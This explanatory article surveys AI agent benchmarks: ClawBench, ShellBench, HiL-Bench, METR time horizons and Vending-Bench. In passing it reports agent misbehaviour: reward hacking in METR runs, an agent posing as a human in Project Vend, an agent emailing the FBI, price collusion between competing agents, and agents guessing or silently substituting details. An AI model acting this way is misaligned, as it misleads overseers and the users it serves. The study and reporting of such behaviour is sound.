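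The jobs use 31 working websites that XLANG Lab built and runs, including email, banking and team chat sites. The sites don't change their layout without warning or block automated visitors, and the testers can reset them after every run. Jobs have 27 checkpoints on average, and a program can verify most of them from the computer's final state. An agent gets a partial score for the checkpoints it meets, but a job counts as complete only if the agent meets all of them.

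In the original tests of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it completed only 20.6% of the jobs. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0%. The agents lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. They rarely had trouble with basic clicking or coding.

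OpenAI reports higher scores for newer models: 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores, so the share of jobs that GPT-6 Astra completes could be well below 72.6%. They are comparable to the earlier 54.8%, not the 20.6%, but only roughly, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the jobs that work without internet access.

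It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from changes during the job. XLANG Lab lists handling such changes among the agents' main weaknesses, but only ten of the 108 jobs include them. On those ten, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% to 46%, compared with about 49% across all jobs. That gap is small for a sample of ten, and those jobs may differ from the rest in other ways.

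### Live websites

Copies of websites leave out much of what makes real ones hard for agents to use. Neurohive's *ClawBench* mentions cookie banners and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated visitors. Live sites also have logins and forms that accept only certain inputs. They get redesigned, vary by region or account, and sometimes test different versions of a page on different visitors.

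*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on 153 everyday tasks, including buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. A browser extension blocks only the final request, such as the one that would place an order, so the tasks run on the real sites without producing real orders or applications.

A person completed each task first. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the agent's run with the person's to judge whether the agent had done the required steps and entered the right details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. But human reviewers agreed with 93% of its verdicts on its own runs, and they gave it a slightly higher success rate than it gave itself.

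| Model | Success rate on ClawBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

All eight models failed on the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. GPT-5.4 often gave up early and averaged only 13 tool calls per task, while GLM-5 ran into the 30-minute time limit on 69 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, partly because agents kept retrying pages that had blocked them.

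Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and then didn't submit. Others stopped just short of it. In a case from Sina Tech's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product in an online cosmetics shop, put it in the cart and went to the checkout, but stopped halfway through typing the street address. Qwen 3.5 got to the end of an insurance form of about 40 screens. When a date field rejected its entry, it entered the date another way. When the site rejected a Canadian postcode, the model substituted an American one, which a real customer might not want.

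These scores depend on both what agents can do and what websites allow. A run usually counts as a failure if the site blocks the agent, and a more capable model won't necessarily get past a barrier meant to keep agents out. For the person who wanted the appointment, the result is the same whatever caused the failure. The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a code sent by phone or a government ID check.

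ClawBench also can't show how much any single obstacle matters, because live sites can change between runs. A perturbation test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat their tests exactly, and each model attempted each task only once.

Current agents would probably do better, though the ClawBench results don't include them. On WebVoyager, an older benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 live websites, an agent that uses Claude Fable 5 scores 99.19%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. Live pages alone are therefore no longer much of an obstacle. But Zhang and colleagues classify WebVoyager's tasks as looking things up, whereas their own tasks require the agent to submit something, often with personal details. An agent that is excellent at looking things up can still get stuck at a login or payment page.

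A more recent study of browsing agents also found purchases to be the weak point. The company Decodo rated 45 agents on ten capabilities, such as filling in forms and working across several tabs, and gave up to two points for each. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (September 2026) reports that no agent got the full 20 points. Claude for Chrome got 18, and *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists Amazon Nova Act with the same score.

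Decodo based its ratings on vendors' documentation as well as practical tests, so a score of 18 out of 20 describes the range of things an agent can do, not a 90% success rate. Transactions had the lowest average, 0.43 out of 2, because agents could often reach the checkout but not complete the purchase. Some of that may be deliberate, since a company might prefer to leave the payment to the customer.

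## Short requests and disordered files

People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know. Someone who asks for a dinner spot tonight may have a budget, a fixed time to be home and guests with allergies, but those details are in emails, receipts and chat messages. The agent has to find the relevant records, work out which are current, settle conflicts between them and meet every requirement in the finished work. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the result.

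### How ShellBench tests everyday requests

ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday tasks in messy folders, tests all of these steps together. Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 anonymized requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a scenario for each of the 233 largest coherent groups. Developers turned these scenarios into 100 tasks and filled each task's workspace with realistic files. Four people other than its developer reviewed each task.

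The tasks therefore follow patterns in real requests but are not a random sample of them. Most include a complication, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or a phishing email. An automated check, based on runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, also took each task's difficulty into account. An agent's success rate is probably lower on ShellBench than across everything people ask of it.

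A language model grades 90 of the tasks, and code tests grade the other ten. The 90 model-graded tasks have a median request length of 43 words and a median of 188 files. Each has 5 to 13 criteria, some checking that the work is correct and others that the agent avoided a harmful step. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, which Koc and colleagues call all-or-nothing grading.

The main comparison covers 12 models in five harnesses at three effort settings, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 53,100 runs. (One model didn't run in one of the harnesses.) The full results add seven models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and bring the total to 84,600.

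### The dinner-planning task

In one task, the user asks the agent to choose a dinner spot for Zainab after work and write a short note that rules out the near-misses and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". The workspace has 180 files in 11 folders.

The requirements are scattered across those folders. Priya's shellfish restriction is in a WhatsApp chat, and Nathan's sesame allergy is in a booking email. Receipts show that the group usually spends about £35 to £38 each. Zainab needs travel time after work and has to finish by 8:45.

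Some of the records are out of date. A web page saved in May lists Marlowe Bistro as open on Tuesday evenings, but according to an email from that afternoon, it is closed for a private event. Other records are easy to confuse. Baan Thai has a table at 19:15 at its Battersea branch. Its Bloomsbury branch is closer, but uses shrimp paste in its curries and sesame oil in its dressing.

Kesar Kitchen in Clerkenwell meets every requirement. It has confirmed a table for four at 19:15 and noted both allergies, and a £20 voucher keeps the bill within the usual range. To pass, the note has to recommend Kesar Kitchen, explain why the other places won't work and name five records: the chat, the calendar entry, the past spending, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers.

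| Result of the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Met all nine criteria | 152 |
| Failed only because the note didn't name the required files | 331 |
| Right restaurant, but failed on something else | 39 |
| Wrong restaurant | 9 |
| Total | 531 |

The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs (98%), so they were very good at finding the records and settling the conflicts, but only 29% of runs passed. In one failed run, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five files.

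### Finding information and then leaving it out

The same problem affects other tasks. According to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), 51% of failures on ShellBench involved omissions, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. So in about 44% of all ShellBench failures, the agent found something it needed and then left it out.

Reading more doesn't seem to solve this. In Claude Code, models read 61% more file text than their average across the harnesses Koc and colleagues could measure, and in Pi they read 28% less. But the average success rate was slightly lower in Claude Code. This is weak evidence about the effect of reading, because the harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools.

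Agents are especially likely to miss requirements that the request doesn't mention. In another task, the plan had to ensure someone could collect a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm. The agent failed this criterion in 422 of 531 runs. Koc and colleagues note that a plan fails if it doesn't mention the pickup, so the criterion partly measures whether the answer is complete.

Koc concludes that finding information, reasoning about it and keeping it through to the final answer are different capabilities. The dinner task fits that description well but doesn't show why agents drop the details. An agent might lose track of the instruction to name its files, or include some files and wrongly assume they are enough.

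### Success rates by model and harness

The three best models in the main comparison are within 1.1 points of each other, although GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much per run as GPT-6 Astra. The harness made little difference on average. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the average success rate ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Individual models varied more:

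| Model | Average success rate | Best harness | Worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | Pi (65.3%) | Claude Code (55.4%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | Hermes (65.3%) | OpenClaw and Codex (60.0%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | Hermes (64.7%) | Claude Code (53.2%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | Codex (63.7%) | Claude Code (54.1%) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | Pi (56.0%) | Claude Code (38.1%) |

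Koc and colleagues calculate that the choice of model explains 95.7% of the variation between combinations of model and harness, while the choice of harness explains less than 0.4%. The model's share is so high partly because the comparison includes some very weak models. Among the five strongest models, the choice of model explains 65.6% and the choice of harness 16.5%.

A few pairings of model and harness work badly, and the averages don't show it. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. It failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that there was no finished file to grade. They can't tell whether the model, the harness or the computers caused those failures.

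The ranking of models also depends on the effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% across the three settings but 66.4% at the highest, compared with 64.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It also had the best score of any combination, 70.0% in Pi. Someone who always uses the highest setting would therefore pick a different model from the one at the top of the table.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the OpenClaw harness, led the study. OpenClaw came first, but by only 0.01 points over Pi, so the result hardly favors it. The researchers also report that OpenClaw was the slowest harness and, on average, the most expensive. A more serious concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the models tested and also judged the work, so it could have favored its own answers.

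The judge also made mistakes in both directions. Human reviewers agreed with 186 of the 198 passes they checked, but only 64 of the 80 fails. When Koc and colleagues had the judge repeatedly grade 40 unchanged pieces of work, six received both a pass and a fail. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Whether an omission is a real failure

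Koc defends all-or-nothing grading by arguing that one missing requirement can decide whether work is ready to use. In the dinner task, the user explicitly asked for the file names, so a note without them is incomplete. The names would also let someone who remembers seeing Marlowe Bistro listed as open check the agent's reasoning without looking through 180 files.

But the 331 notes that failed only on this point would still have sent the group to the right restaurant, and they received the same grade as a note that recommended a closed one. The request also doesn't specify which files were decisive. The rubric lists five, and a note that omits any of them fails, though another careful person might have chosen only three or four.

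The omission is a failure to follow the request, but a much smaller one than a wrong answer, and a single pass-or-fail score can't show the difference. How much it matters depends on the work. An accountant may be unable to use a correct total without its sources, but most people would happily try a recommended restaurant without them.

Without the requirement to name files, 483 of the 531 dinner runs would pass, raising the success rate from 29% to 91%. Success rates across the benchmark would also rise, because 77 of the tasks have at least one criterion of this kind, but the size of the rise depends on how many runs failed only on those criteria.

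A laxer standard also changes how the harnesses rank. When Koc and colleagues regraded the same work without the criteria about naming files and out-of-date information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts at the dinner task show how this could happen. Eight of its nine runs in Codex failed only because they didn't name the files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. Dropping the criteria about out-of-date information is harder to justify than dropping those about naming files, since relying on an old record can make the answer wrong.

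### Which record to believe

Agents easily settled the conflict in the dinner task because an email explained that the old listing was wrong. A conflict between two records is harder to settle when neither record includes an explanation. In another ShellBench task, the current version of a file has gaps that rows from an obsolete version appear to fill, so an agent trying to produce a complete table has a reason to use the wrong source.

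*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) covers this problem in professional work, with 388 tasks that require agents to work out how files depend on each other and which version came from which. The strongest agents at the time still struggled with them.

Many coding projects contain an instruction file that tells agents how to write code for the project, and people often forget to update it when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) where it contradicted the existing code. They followed the code in 4.2%.

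Claude Code reported the conflict between the outdated file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex CLI followed the file without mentioning the conflict in 60 of its 80 runs, and in the other 20 it rewrote the existing code to match the file. The study proposes a one-sentence fix, which these runs didn't include.

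Following the file is defensible because it contains explicit instructions from the project's owners, and an agent can't always know whether they forgot to update the file or haven't yet updated the code. In that situation, Claude Code's report is much more useful than silence because it lets the owner correct the work, though asking before writing the code would be even better.

### Asking or guessing

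The answer to the dinner task is in the files, but sometimes only the user knows what a request means. For example, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a user who asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Language models often pick one interpretation and answer without mentioning the other.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recognize such gaps. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, put three to five gaps in each of 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks. About 42% of the gaps were missing details, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

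Agents could ask questions through a tool. If a question addressed one of the gaps, another language model returned the answer. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing. The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs:

| Tasks | Model | Given every detail | Had to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions that were relevant |
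|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
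| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had every detail, but did far worse when they had to ask for some of those details. The two GPT models rarely asked. In the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about more of the missing details, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

These scores partly reflect how hard it is to find every gap, since one wrong guess is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once. That is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on the database tasks, where it asked about most of the gaps.

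An agent can't solve this by asking about everything, because people would find that slower than doing the work themselves. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the last two columns into a single score:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The highest score was 57.5%, which Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

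Asking every question at the start doesn't work well either. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could read the request and look at the database, but only 11% when it could read only the request. Most gaps become visible only during the work, when an agent may already have committed to a guess.

Research reports have a similar problem that is harder to see. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question included something the first had left out. The first question lacked limits such as a time or place in 45% of these cases, precise terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%.

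Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, for instance by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". All three agents they tested wrote reports that covered significantly less of what the original question asked for. The agents often didn't notice that something was missing, and when they did, they usually continued without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training.

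However, for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. A reader could therefore check the citations and find no problem, even if the report answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

Agents sometimes guess even when they can recognize ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked the question. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. That is worrying for large folders, where an agent can nearly always find a file that supports some answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In the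 other, agents tended to invent missing details when they used tools.

Newer agents may ask more often. HiL-Bench and the study of research reports both used models from before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, and agents seem to guess partly because of how they are trained. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model to improve its Ask-F1 score. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

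## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

A long job gives an agent many chances to guess wrong, leave something out or misread a page. Even a low error rate can ruin most attempts if a single error is enough to spoil the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the job has 100 steps. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so it fails nearly two times in three. If it catches and repairs half its errors, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

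| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A job ten times as long therefore needs an error rate about ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

### When the arithmetic fails

This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent (an error on one doesn't change the odds on another), and that any unrepaired error makes the whole task fail. These assumptions often don't hold in real work, sometimes in the agent's favor. If an agent mistypes a file name, it usually gets an error message and tries again, which takes a few seconds.

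Errors also cluster in some jobs. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its jobs and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 57% of 100-step jobs without an error, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly across all jobs.

Long tasks can be harder than a fixed error rate per step would imply. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the model Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at its hundredth turn.

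A step can also be harder because it is part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two reasoning models a short and a long version of the same task. The long version had twice as many steps, but both versions began with the same ones. In all four experiments, accuracy on those shared steps was lower in the long version. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect in office work is unknown.

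Checking doesn't always help either, since models that reconsider their answers sometimes replace correct ones with wrong ones. In the 99% example, a check that fixes half the errors but also ruins one correct step in 200 leaves the error rate almost unchanged.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps, so it is easier to measure their length by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this approach to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

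1. Choose the tasks. METR has well over a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.
2. Time people on them. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
3. Run the agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work.
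4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. Find the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% horizons.

The fitted curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon is based on an average success rate of 50%, but the chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

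METR's human times probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need, because the people it timed were new to each project. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The latest horizons

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. Only 19 were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set.

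METR's researchers added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work week is a rough figure because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Faisal also gives no success rate for it, so it is hard to compare with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

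The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and lowered it after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the effect at up to 20% for recent models and less for older ones. Metavert also reports that reviewers who rechecked successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours rejected at least 16% as illegitimate. Reward hacking can therefore inflate the results that matter most for long horizons.

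The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single horizon.

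A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

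### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which often requires people to consult colleagues or know a project's history. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find the information they needed. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A 12-hour horizon on clean tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle 12 hours of an employee's work.

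The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design a new test of AI that METR's researchers could use, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

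Some critics think METR's chart greatly overstates what AI agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's own records of research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but part of it could come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a model's scores on other benchmarks. Also, some of the tasks employees give agents may be impossible, whereas METR's contractors had completed most of the tasks in its set.

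### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing is

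$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

By definition, the chance is one half when *t* equals the 50% horizon, *T*. That gives λ = ln 2 / *T*, and substituting it back produces

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. It is equivalent to multiplying together the success rates of the individual steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a half-life of about 69 steps. If it repairs half its errors, the half-life doubles to about 138 steps.

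Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent can do at any chosen success rate *p*:

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, it predicts:

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

If the model is right, an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a few minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon to check this against. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

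The 80% horizon does allow a test. The half-life model predicts that it should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whatever the agent. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Individual models vary, as these figures from *The Ineliminable Anchor* and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, show:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
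| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The constant-hazard model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but predicts a longer 80% horizon for GPT-5 than was measured. This means GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than it would if its hazard rate were constant, and less often on very long ones.

### What the mismatch means

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It might make most of its mistakes while working out what to do, for instance, and then have a fairly easy time carrying out the plan. Analysts test for this with a more flexible curve:

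$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, falls over time when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton that found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. The models' values imply that the 80% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which fits METR's measurements much better than a constant hazard does. In 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that the hazard probably declines.

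But the same mismatch can appear even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the other half have a half-life of 32 hours. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the runs that last longest are mainly on easy tasks, which makes it look as if the risk of failure falls during a run.

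Zhao proves that the success curve alone can't show which of these explanations is right. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

If the hazard is constant, succeeding at a task four times in a row is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

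This reading also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on that, because the first steps that both versions shared were harder in the longer one. The apparent rise in hazard could instead mean that long tasks are harder from the start.

If an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on, it makes sense to break the job into short pieces and check each one. If it becomes less likely to fail, a person should check the beginning most carefully and interrupt less after that. Published time horizons don't show which approach is better, but a company could find out by recording where its own agents go wrong.

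### Agents that run a business

Time horizons come from tasks that last hours or days. To see how agents perform over weeks, some companies have let them run a business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

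In the second phase, later in 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and expanded to three locations. Claudius could now search the web and look up customer records and stock levels. AllMind's *Project Vend* adds that Claudius worked with two other agents, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius. A third-quarter update put revenue at $2,649, about 18% of a $15,000 target.

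The shop eventually made a profit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though employees could still manipulate the agent and it ran into legal problems. The model, the tools and the organization all changed, so the trial can't show which of them made the shop profitable.

Many of Claudius' losses had little to do with accumulated errors. An agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks persistently will do so from the first day, and a longer trial mostly gives people more time to discover this weakness.

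Researchers can use simulations to repeat the same long job. In Vending-Bench, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the first version, agents sometimes broke down badly over thousands of steps. Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when profits fell, wrongly concluded that it was the victim of cybercrime and emailed the FBI.

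The second version of Vending-Bench covers a full year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. Both were coherent enough to stay in business for the whole year, but they made far less than the about $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

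Andon Labs also has agents compete with each other. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This balance isn't directly comparable with the February scores, because competitors affect both prices and sales. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

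AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, is less structured. Several agents from different companies each get a computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal for days or weeks. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and later organized a gathering in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Viewers could offer advice during the fundraising and a volunteer helped with the gathering, so these results don't show what the agents would have managed alone.

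### Lost context, loops and early mistakes

Long runs go wrong in several ways that look similar from outside but need different remedies.

An agent can lose information, such as a supplier's price or a customer's instruction, when the harness trims the history during a long run. Using a more accurate model doesn't restore what was trimmed. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the harness trims the history at 69,000 tokens. The agent can keep notes and set reminders, but these help only if it writes down the right things and reads them later.

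An agent can also get stuck in a loop, repeating an action that has already failed, even when the prompt still contains all the information it needs. Loops waste time and money, but they are fairly easy to spot because the number of actions keeps rising while nothing changes. A harness can stop the run after a set number of attempts. Loops were common in early agents. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting after a mistake.

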